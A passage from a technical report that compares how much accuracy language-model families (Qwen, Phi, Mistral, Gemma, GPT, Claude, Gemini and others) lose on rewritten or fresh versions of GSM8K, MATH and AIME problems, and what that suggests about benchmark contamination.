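Some Qwen models did lose more accuracy than models with similar scores on the originals. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.6% of the originals, close to GPT-4o's 83.5%, but only 67.7% of the variants, compared with GPT-4o's 76.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct nearly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the originals but scored almost 8 points lower on the variants. Phi-4 solved fewer originals than either Qwen model, yet it beat the 3B model on the variants and came within a point of the 7B model.

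Each of the 115 original problems is worth 0.9 points, so a difference of this size between two models could be partly due to chance. A second study, *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), altered problems differently and also found a large loss for Qwen2.5-Math. Twelve PhD students edited 279 problems from level 5, the hardest level in MATH. They wrote two versions of each problem, one with a simple change that keeps the solution method and one with a hard change that makes the original method fail. They altered as few words as possible while ensuring that the answer changed. The models received no worked examples and could not run code.

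Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set, which developers may legitimately use, and 115 came from its test set. The gaps in the table are the differences in accuracy between the original problems and the versions with simple changes. The last column gives accuracy on the versions with hard changes.

| Model | Original accuracy | Gap, training problems | Gap, test problems | Accuracy after hard changes |
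|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 0.6 | −2.6 | 78.5 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | −1.2 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 4.9 | −3.5 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 26.5 |
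| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 9.8 | −1.7 | 10.0 |
| Mathstral-7B | 36.6 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 14.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 27.6 | −2.4 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2 | 0.6 | −7.0 | 14.3 |

Across all 279 problems, Qwen2.5-Math lost 7.2 points, more than any other model in this table. On the test problems alone, the families rank very differently than on GSM1k. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest loss, at eight questions, while Phi-3.5-mini gained eight. A gain that large probably reflects chance, or simple changes that happened to suit the model, so Claude's loss calls for the same caution.

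### Can familiarity survive a change of numbers?

The split between training and test problems offers a check on the method itself. If a model trained on the training problems, its familiarity ought to raise its accuracy on them, and a useful variant should remove the advantage. For some models it did, and for others it did not:

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple change | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple change |
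|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 43.3 | 42.1 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.5 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 53.0 |

MetaMath-13B, a specialised maths model, solved 32.3% of the training problems but only 5.2% of the test problems. After the simple changes to the problems, it solved 7% to 8% of both sets, so its advantage on the training problems depended almost entirely on their original versions.

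Mathstral, Mistral AI's mathematics model, also scored 16 points higher on the training problems. These problems do not seem easier in general, because GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B had no comparable advantage on them. Mathstral kept 14 of its 16 points after the simple changes. The most likely explanation is that it had learned how to solve these kinds of problems and could apply the steps to new numbers. The hard changes, which make those steps fail, cut its advantage to 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falls between the two, keeping 9 of its 21 points.

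Mathstral's scores on the two portions suggest that it is quite familiar with the training problems, although its gap of about 1 point on them would, by itself, suggest no familiarity.

### How much of the drop comes from the variants themselves?

RV-Bench includes a second set that can serve as a control. Hong and colleagues rewrote 115 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, as maths questions. They reasoned that models had seen these exercises as coding tasks and that the maths versions would be unfamiliar. If memory of published maths problems caused the drops, changing the numbers should reduce accuracy much less on this set.

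Averaged over the 33 models, accuracy fell 9.9 points on the MATH variants and 9.8 on the LeetCode variants. Familiarity could still explain part of both drops, because the original LeetCode numbers and answers may have been public too. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the similar drops, is that randomly chosen values tend to make a problem harder than the values its author chose. Larger numbers are probably not the cause, since calculation errors did not rise significantly. The comparison between models is more reliable than the average drop, because all of them answered the same variants.

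Wrong answer keys can also lower measured accuracy. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three earlier programs for automatically rewriting benchmark problems gave correct answers to only 80% to 87% of their rewritten MATH problems. If 13% of the key is wrong, a model that solves every problem will appear to lose 13 points.

In their own method, the language model Qwen3-Max writes a new version of a problem with different numbers and, for word problems, a different story. For example, a GSM8K question about the price per page of two notebooks became one about the price per sheet of four sketchbooks. A second model translates the new problem into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and a third tries to prove the answer. The researchers keep a problem only if Lean accepts the proof and the proven answer matches the question. People who checked 600 of the retained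 problems found no errors.

They then tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families on about 200 rewritten problems at each level of MATH. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points at level 1, 12.0 at level 2 and 10.5 at level 3. Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy at every level, by up to 15.1 points. At 50% accuracy on 200 problems, chance alone can move a gap by up to about 10 points either way, so the largest losses are more convincing than the rest. They tested no Phi, Mistral or closed models.

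Some models improved on the rewritten problems, and Zhou and colleagues traced several of these gains to clearer wording. For example, one original problem asks what value of x "will give the maximum value" of an expression, and some models may answer with the maximum itself. The rewritten problem asks more directly for the x at which the expression reaches its maximum.

They also checked whether features of the rewriting predicted the drops in accuracy. Changes in length, wording and the size of numbers had almost no correlation with the drops. Longer solutions and longer proofs correlated weakly with larger drops (at most 0.17), so some rewritten problems may be slightly harder. They conclude that the drops show the models are sensitive to reformulation and may partly reflect memorisation, but that they do not prove the models trained on the test questions.

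The method also favours problems that current provers can handle. It kept 92% of the sampled problems at level 1 but only 34% at level 5, the hardest level, so the level 5 results cover only about a third of those problems, the ones that are easier to prove.

### Why did the earliest test on MATH show much larger drops?

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) reported losses of 58% to 80%, far above anything in the later work. The study rewrote 2,060 of MATH's 5,000 test problems as programs that generate new versions, produced three versions of each, and tested models including GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2, Yi, Qwen and Mistral's Mixtral. GPT-4 had the smallest loss, 58.35%.

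That percentage is relative, and a model gets credit only for problems it solves in the original and in all three new versions. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals (26.0% of the benchmark) but met the stricter condition on only 541 (10.8%), a loss of 15.2 percentage points. The loss can never be negative, because a problem that a model fails in the original gets no credit even if the model solves the new versions. A problem that it solves in the original but misses in any new version adds to the loss, even if the first answer was lucky.

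The requirement to solve three versions explains only a little of the gap, since Srivastava and colleagues found nearly the same gap with one. The prompt and the difficulty of some new versions probably mattered more. The prompt was simple and did not ask the models to reason step by step, and the researchers expected better prompting to shrink the gap. Some of the new versions are also much harder than the originals. One original problem is to find the chance that two spinners, numbered from 1 to 9, give a two-digit even product. The program that generates its new versions can put five-digit numbers on the spinners, add more sections and require products with up to ten digits. GPT-4 solved the original but reported no solution for each of the three new versions.

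The marking program also handled answers from Claude 2.1 and the Mistral models poorly, because these models tended to write out their working anyway. Comparing their gaps with GPT-4's would therefore mix the effects of familiarity and formatting. Huang and colleagues asked for step-by-step solutions and tested newer models, and they did not see losses nearly this large after simple changes.

Two comparisons from 2023 used other designs. Wei and colleagues, in their report on the Skywork language models, compared models' loss on GSM8K with their loss on newly generated look-alike problems. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts each next word, so a markedly lower loss on GSM8K suggests that the model is familiar with its text, even if it cannot solve the problems. This comparison does not measure how many points of accuracy that familiarity adds. Keiran Paster instead tested models on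 a Hungarian school-leaving exam. Because the exam has no matched original, it gives no replica gap and can only flag models that rank much lower on the exam than their GSM8K scores predict.

### Do recent Phi and Mistral models still lose accuracy?

Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model from late 2024, appears to lose little accuracy. Its gap on RV-Bench is 5.4 points, less than half that of either Phi-3 model and close to that of o1-preview. Khanna, Rastogi and colleagues at the education company MathGPT.ai also found small gaps for Phi-4 models when they ran small open-weight models on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. The five Phi-4 models had gaps between −3.0 and 2.7 points, with a mean of 0.3. Five Qwen3 models had gaps between 2.3 and 3.7 points, with a mean of 2.9.

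These figures are rougher than those of Mirzadeh and colleagues because they come from comparing variants of 100 questions with a much larger set of originals. The company also labels its GSM8K column "GSM1k" but describes it as OpenAI's 2021 test set, so the scores in that column are not results on Scale AI's replica.

Their second test gave less consistent results. Khanna and colleagues chose 90 MATH problems and reworded them while keeping the numbers and the mathematics. These are the resulting losses:

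| Phi model | Loss | Qwen3 model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 8.9 | Qwen3-0.6B | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 12.2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.7 |
| Phi-4 | 2.2 | Qwen3-4B | 8.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 13.3 | Qwen3-8B | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.1 | Qwen3-14B | 5.6 |

Each problem is worth 1.1 points, and the researchers picked the problems by hand. Phi-4-reasoning solved 12 fewer problems on the fresh version, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model of the same size, solved one fewer. Because the loss varies this much within the Phi family, the results can't show whether Phi or Qwen loses more accuracy.

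None of these studies tests Mistral Small 3, Magistral or Ministral 3. The newest Mistral model in any of them is Mathstral, from 2024, so the studies don't show whether Mistral's gap has shrunk, as Phi's appears to have.

### What happens when the change makes the problem harder?

Accuracy drops much more on harder variants, and the models rank in a different order. Mirzadeh and colleagues added one or two clauses to their GSM-Symbolic problems, or inserted a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total.

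| Model | New numbers only | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 50.0 | 24.5 | 10.8 | 15.9 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost no accuracy when only the numbers changed, but adding two clauses to the problems lowered its accuracy by 46 points. Familiarity with GSM8K can hardly explain that drop, since the version with new numbers was just as unfamiliar. The drops on harder problems mostly reflect how well a model handles longer reasoning and distraction.

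The hard changes in MATH-Perturb raise the difficulty too, but they also show how familiarity with an original problem can hurt a model. One original problem seats ten people at a round table and asks for the chance that three people chosen at random sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. This is true in only a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12.

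Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to a memorised method or answer. The rest had ordinary causes, such as missed cases and algebra slips. Every model lost accuracy on these problems, including those with no gap after simple changes, so the total drop is a poor measure of familiarity for any family.

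### Where do the rankings agree?

The final table compares the mean gaps on variants that keep the original solution method with those on GSM1k. The GSM1k figures come from its final version, except Gemma's, which is from May 2024. The MATH-Perturb column covers only simple changes to test problems. The last column shows the number of sets on which a family's mean gap is larger than OpenAI's.

Gemma's gap is larger on all four sets, and Phi's and Mistral's are larger on three. Yi and Qwen each appear in only two of the sets and have a larger gap in both, though one of Yi's results comes from a single model. Llama 3 has a larger gap on two sets and a smaller one on the other two.

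The open-weight families rank differently from one set to another. Mistral's mean is the smallest of the open-weight families on GSM1k but the largest on GSM-Symbolic. Phi is second on GSM1k and last among the open-weight families on RV-Bench. Some disagreement is natural, because a family can have been exposed to GSM8K and not to MATH. But different models were also tested on each set, often only one or two from a family, and including different model sizes could reorder most of the open-weight families.

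| Family | GSM1k | GSM-Symbolic | MATH-Perturb | RV-Bench (MATH) | Gap larger than OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 5.8 | not tested | not tested | 13.4 | 2 of 2 |
| Phi | 3.8 | 6.7 | −7.0 | 10.0 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3 | 3.5 | −0.6 | −1.7 | 11.7 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma | 3.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 4 of 4 |
| Mistral | 2.3 | 6.9 | −0.9 | 12.5 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen | no figure | not tested | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2 of 2 |
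| Claude | about 0 or below | not tested | 3.9 | 8.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini | about 0 or below | not tested | 0.6 | 8.0 | 1 of 3 |
| OpenAI | about 0 or below | 1.3 | 0.9 | 7.0 | |

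## Do frontier models also lose accuracy when the problems are harder?

Frontier models lose little or no accuracy on fresh versions of GSM8K, but they do lose accuracy on fresh versions of well-known competition problems. The loss depends heavily on who made the new versions. Strong models lose an average of 14 points in one study and 4 in another on the same contest.

Most of the evidence comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America runs it as two 15-problem exams a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 (*MAS-OPD*, 2026), so one year's AIME is a benchmark of only 30 problems. The 2025 exams took place on 6 and 12 February, a year after the 2024 exams (*USA*, 2026), so AIME 2024 has had longer to spread online and enter training data.

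### How does VeRA produce fresh problems?

People wrote the templates for GSM-Symbolic and the programs for RV-Bench by hand. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, which they call the teacher, do this work. For each original problem, GPT-5 writes a template (the question with blanks for its numbers and names), a generator (a program that picks suitable values), and an answer program that checks the values and computes the answer.

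In one AIME 2024 problem, triangle ABC has incentre I, circumcentre O, circumradius R = 13 and inradius r = 6, and IA is perpendicular to OI. The solver must find AB · AC. A standard formula gives OI² = R(R − 2r), and the right angle at I gives IA² = R² − OI² = 2Rr. Since AB · AC = IA² + 4Rr, the answer is 6Rr, or 468. The answer program can also compute the answer for other valid values, such as R = 89 and r = 22, which give 11,748. The published version with those values is in Spanish, because the rewriting can change the names, story and language as well as the numbers.

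The team accepted a specification only if its code ran, its generator produced valid values, and its answer program gave the known answer for the original numbers. A language model also checked each new question for contradictions and ambiguity. GPT-5 had up to 20 attempts per problem and succeeded on every GSM8K and AIME problem, but on only 89 of the 100 in Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set whose problems are at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. For the other 11, the new version restates the original problem.

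Six PhD-level auditors solved all 220 AIME and Beyond-AIME items without seeing the code and accepted every one. They found no errors among the 209 items that were actually new, so the error rate is probably below 1.4%, or below 2.0% if versions that share an answer program also share its errors. Wrong answers in the key therefore can't explain a drop of many points. The GSM8K versions went through only the automatic checks.

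### How much did each model lose?

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025, covering nine families, with five attempts at every problem. The table gives the models' gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Weights | GSM8K gap | Beyond-AIME gap | AIME 2025 gap | AIME 2024 gap | AIME 2024, original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | open | −0.2 | 2.4 | 19.7 | 29.0 | 84.7 |
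| GLM-4.6 | open | −0.7 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.1 high | closed | −1.3 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 16.7 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 high | closed | −1.5 | −1.8 | 4.0 | 15.3 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | −1.1 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 14.7 | 88.0 |
| Seed-1.6-1015 high | closed | −0.7 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 14.3 | 89.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Lite-1015 high | closed | −0.7 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 87.3 |
| Kimi K2-0905 | open | −0.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 14.0 | 65.3 |
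| Qwen3-Max-0923 | closed | −1.4 | −5.2 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 82.7 |
| Seed-1.6-Thinking-0715 | closed | −0.8 | −1.4 | 4.7 | 13.3 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | open | −1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Thinking | open | −0.3 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 13.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | closed | −0.5 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 94.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 8.4 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 11.4 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | closed | −0.9 | −1.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 84.0 |
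| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | closed | −1.7 | −1.8 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 48.7 |
| Mean of all 16 | | −0.35 | 1.04 | 7.08 | 14.21 | 84.46 |

Every model lost accuracy on both AIME sets, and the losses changed the ranking. On AIME 2024, GLM-4.6 fell from joint fourth place to twelfth, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from thirteenth to eighth.

On GSM8K, 15 of the 16 models did slightly better on the new versions, possibly because of flaws in the original problems. In a separate run, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the original problems but only 10 of the rewritten ones. Kimi K2 Thinking, the exception on GSM8K, scored erratically throughout the study, so its gaps are hard to interpret.

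The open-weight models lost more on average, but mainly because of MiniMax M2:

| Group | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Beyond-AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, all six | 16.6 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Open-weight, without MiniMax M2 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Closed, all ten | 12.8 | 6.2 | −0.8 |

Without MiniMax M2, the groups differ by 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 0.2 on AIME 2025, both less than one problem in 30. They differ more clearly on Beyond-AIME, where all six open-weight models lost accuracy and six of the ten closed models gained. If the Beyond-AIME gap reflects the effect of rewriting without familiarity, it should be subtracted from each group's AIME gap. That leaves 12.4 points on AIME 2024 for the open-weight models and 13.6 for the closed ones, so the closed models then have the larger gap. The VeRA results therefore don't consistently suggest that closed models depend less on familiar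 competition problems.

### Does familiarity explain the drop?

Frontier models' accuracy fell clearly only on AIME, which is both hard and widely circulated, and it fell twice as far on the older exam. It barely changed on GSM8K, which circulates widely but is easy for these models, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but circulates much less. Cheng and colleagues argue that if rewriting tended to make problems confusing or wrong, accuracy should have fallen on those two sets as well.

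Which model writes the new versions doesn't seem to matter much. GPT-5 lost 15.3 points on AIME 2024, slightly more than average, even though it wrote the new versions itself. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote them instead, the mean gaps were 12.8 points for 2024 and 6.9 for 2025. With Claude Opus 4.6, they were 15.1 and 6.3.

One of DeepSeek V3.2's failures looks very much like a memorised solution. The model solved an AIME 2024 problem about placing chips on a 5×5 grid, but when the new version used a 1×2 grid, it treated the grid as a 2×2 square. The new grid is far smaller, so extra work can't explain the mistake.

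Thirty problems a year is a small sample, however. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that repeated attempts reduce random variation on each problem but add no new problems. The 95% interval that Cheng and colleagues give for the AIME 2024 loss, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects variation among the 16 models, and all of them answered the same questions. Suppose a model loses 14.2 points because it always solves about four of the originals and always fails their new versions, with no change elsewhere. The standard error over problems is then

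√( 0.142 × 0.858 / 30 ) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points, which gives a margin of about 12.5 points either way. The difference between GPT-5.1's loss on AIME 2024 and Claude's amounts to two problems, and so does the difference between the mean losses on the two exams. Neither is large enough to mean much.

### Could the new versions simply be harder?

Some of the new problems are clearly harder than the originals. In one original, the solver colours the corners of an octagon at random and must work through cases with up to four corners of one colour. The new version uses a 12-sided polygon and requires cases with up to six. Gemini 3 Pro handled the cases up to four correctly but made a mistake at five. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as the model reusing the old solution outside the range where it works, but the new problem would also be longer and easier to get wrong for someone who had never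 seen the original.

The researchers scored how heavily they had edited each exam, combining changes in numbers and text. The average score was 0.28 for AIME 2024 and 0.30 for AIME 2025. They acknowledge that the score measures how much a new version differs from the original, not how much harder it is.

Beyond-AIME is a weaker control for difficulty than it first appears. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues deliberately changed the problems to make them harder, for example by replacing the right angle in the triangle problem with an angle of 60°. For some sets they also had GPT-5 pick the hardest of up to five candidates. These are the mean accuracies of the 16 models:

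| Source | Original | Modified | Hardest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 89.8 | 73.6 | not built |
| AIME 2024 II (14 problems) | 84.9 | 68.7 | 58.6 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3 | 59.5 | 55.0 |
| AMO-Bench (olympiad-level problems) | 31.8 | 44.6 | 40.2 |

The changes lowered accuracy by about 16 points on both AIME sets, left it almost the same on Beyond-AIME, and raised it on AMO-Bench. Accuracy on the modified problems tended towards about 57% regardless of accuracy on the originals, and Beyond-AIME started close to that level. Because even changes intended to add difficulty barely affected accuracy on Beyond-AIME, its stability under milder changes is weak evidence that those add no difficulty.

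Models with high starting scores do not always lose many points, though. Ten models solved more than 86% of the AIME 2024 originals, and all ten lost at least 11 points. Six models scored that high on the AIME 2025 originals, but five of them lost 5 points or less. Something about AIME 2024 or its new versions must account for the difference, and familiarity with the original problems is a plausible explanation.

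For a cleaner test, Cheng and colleagues suggest applying the method to a contest held after every tested model had finished training. If familiarity causes the loss, the loss should disappear on that contest. AIME 2026 would suit these 16 models.

### Do hand-made variants give the same result?

Frontier models lose much less accuracy on AIME 2024. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaced the numbers in AIME problems by hand, using ranges meant to preserve the difficulty. It did the same for 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), an easier contest. Each altered problem has up to five versions, and the gaps below use the average accuracy across them. The last four models all build on Qwen2.5, and three were trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

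| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Seed-Think v1.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| o4-mini high | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 12.8 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 6.6 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 11.2 | 11.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The four strongest models lost an average of 4.0 points on AIME 2024. Yao and colleagues could vary the numbers in only 24 of the 30 problems, and the size of the set implies that the other six stayed in it unchanged. Adjusting for those six raises the loss to about 5 points, still far below the 14 in VeRA. ByteDance's Seed models give the closest comparison, with Seed-Think v1.6 losing 4.8 points in Yao and colleagues' study and Seed-1.6-Thinking losing 13.3 in VeRA. Both studies started from the same exam, so much of VeRA's larger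 loss probably comes from its choice of new values and wording.

All four strong models also lost more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, whereas the order was reversed in VeRA. If models become more familiar with a contest the longer it has been online, they should lose more on the older exam. SRPO-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this pattern, with their largest losses on the oldest contest, but DAPO-Qwen-32B does not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also solved only 4.8% of the AIME 2025 originals, so its accuracy there could fall by at most 4.8 points.

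Yao and colleagues recommend crediting a model only for problems it solves in every version, much as Srivastava and colleagues did. By that measure, o4-mini's score on AIME 2024 falls from 91.8% to 78.1%. But a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all five only 77% of the time, so the lower score mostly reflects the requirement to solve every version.

### Do models do better on old contests than on new ones?

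A newly held contest avoids the problem of altered questions. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on contests within days of the event and compared their scores with those on the previous year's exam. They used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. For example, a model that matches the top 10% of people on AIME 2025 should score about what the top 10% scored on AIME 2024.

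Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher, although it lost only 7.5 points on RV-Bench's altered MATH problems. The differences were much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest. Because both contests changed by one year, this contrast supports familiarity as a cause.

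The method assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models equally, and this assumption is uncertain with 30 problems a year. Balunovic and colleagues give a margin of 5.4 points for a model at 90% on AIME 2025, but they treat the four attempts at each problem as independent. If a model either always or never solves a given problem, the margin doubles to 10.8 points. An excess of 10 points in one model could then be due to chance, but an excess of 40 could not.

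Even new contests include some problems that resemble older ones. Researchers found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem already online, but judged that these were mostly easy and had little effect on the results.

MathArena also provides some of the little evidence on Phi at this level, since VeRA and VAR-MATH tested no Phi models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 74.2% of AIME 2025 and 46.7% of HMMT 2025, a gap of 27.5 points. The gap was 28.3 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 33.4 for o1, so Phi's AIME score is not unusually high relative to its HMMT score.

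### Do closed models cope better with deliberately harder problems?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, found smaller losses in closed models when they made AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 problems harder. They first had 35 language models answer 2,000 difficult questions and estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test and d is the difficulty of the question. When θ equals d, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Li and colleagues then trained a small network to predict which of two questions is harder, and used its predictions as a reward to train Qwen3-8B to rewrite questions. GPT-5 removed unsolvable questions and wrong answers, and people checked the rest.

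The rewriting often changes the task. In one question, from a separate training set, the task is to find how many draws of 10 marbles from a bag of 100 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The rewritten version raises the target to 99% and specifies an approximation method.

On AIME 2024, the eight closed models lost on average 14.6% of their original accuracy, and the 15 open-weight models lost 43.6%. On AMC 2023 the figures were 3.9% and 21.4%. Many of the open-weight models were much weaker, however, which inflates these relative losses. Mistral Large, for instance, lost 10 points on each contest, which was a third of its AIME score but only a seventh of its AMC score. Comparing only the models that solved more than 80% of the AIME originals gives a narrower difference:

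| Model | Weights | Original | Harder version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | closed | 100.0 | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 93.3 | 86.7 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | open | 93.3 | 80.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | open | 93.3 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | open | 83.3 | 80.0 | 3.3 |

The closed models in this group failed one more problem on average after the rewriting, and the open-weight models failed between two and three more. GPT-5 helped filter the questions, which may also have raised its score if it rejected some valid questions that it could not solve.

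Familiarity can't explain all of these losses. Llama 2 70B fell from 26.7% to 3.3%, but Meta released it in 2023, before AIME 2024 took place. Li and colleagues argue that the losses reflect fragile reasoning more than difficulty, because accuracy also fell when the rewriting changed only the surface of a question. It dropped by 11.4 points on easy questions, 12.9 on medium ones and 18.8 on hard ones. But their surface changes include new numbers and irrelevant information, both of which can make a problem harder. Their significance test confirms that the models failed more questions after rewriting, but it can't show why.

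### How far does "little loss for frontier models" extend?

Strong models usually lose some accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The hand-made variants suggest a loss of about 3 to 7 points. VeRA's figure is larger, at 14 points, probably in part because its altered problems are harder than the originals.

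## How much of a family's gap remains after allowing for overall capability?

Yi, Xwin-Math, Phi and Llama 3 lose about 1 to 3 points more on GSM1k than other models of similar accuracy. Mistral's models lose about the same as their peers. Comparing models of similar accuracy is necessary because the families with the smallest gaps, GPT, Claude and Gemini, also include many of the strongest models. A strong model may solve fresh problems whether or not it has seen the old ones, so its small gap is weak evidence that the old ones were absent from its training data.

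### Why might a stronger model have a smaller gap?

Suppose a model can solve a share a of the problems unaided, and familiarity with the original benchmark lets it answer a share m of those it would otherwise fail. It then scores a + m(1 − a) on the original and a on an equally hard replica, so

gap = m(1 − a)

If m is 20%, a model that can solve half the problems unaided has a gap of 10 points, and a model that can solve 95% has a gap of 1 point. This is a ceiling effect, because familiarity cannot add much to a score already close to 100%.

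Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, deliberately produced a large difference of this kind. They fine-tuned two models on half of GSM8K and compared their accuracy on that half with their accuracy on the other. Under the default settings, the difference was 79 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 points for Phi-2, which was much better at mathematics before fine-tuning. After a single pass through the data, the difference was 8 points for Llama 2 and 9 for Phi-2, so Phi-2's greater skill did not reduce the effect of light exposure.

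### Does the ranking depend on how one measures the loss?

In the final GSM1k results, Phi-2 falls from 56.6% on GSM8k to 50.4% on GSM1k, and Phi-3-medium-128k falls from 86.9% to 82.5%. Phi-2 loses more points (6.3 against 4.4), but its error rate rises by only about 14%, from 43.4% to 49.6%, while Phi-3-medium's rises by about 34%, from 13.1% to 17.5%. If familiarity let every model solve the same share of the problems it would otherwise fail, the error rate would rise by the same percentage at every level of skill.

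Log-odds are another way to put weak and strong models on one scale. For an accuracy p,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 90% has 2.20. Phi-2 loses about 0.25 on this scale and Phi-3-medium-128k about 0.34, so the order reverses again. But the difference of 0.09 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.14, so either model could have the larger true loss.

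Averaging the gaps of each family's models in both units gives:

| Family | Mean GSM8K accuracy | Mean gap, points | Mean gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 56.1 | 5.8 | 0.25 |
| Xwin-Math | 67.3 | 5.3 | 0.24 |
| Phi | 69.6 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 74.6 | 3.5 | 0.19 |
| Mistral (own models) | 65.0 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 | 31.0 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| GPT | 87.5 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Gemini | 84.5 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
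| Claude | 79.8 | −0.8 | −0.05 |

When gaps are measured in log-odds instead of points, the families keep the same order, but the first four are much closer together. Yi's mean gap is about 1.5 times Phi's in points but only about 15% larger in log-odds. The closed families stay near zero in both units, so limited room to drop is not enough to explain their small gaps.
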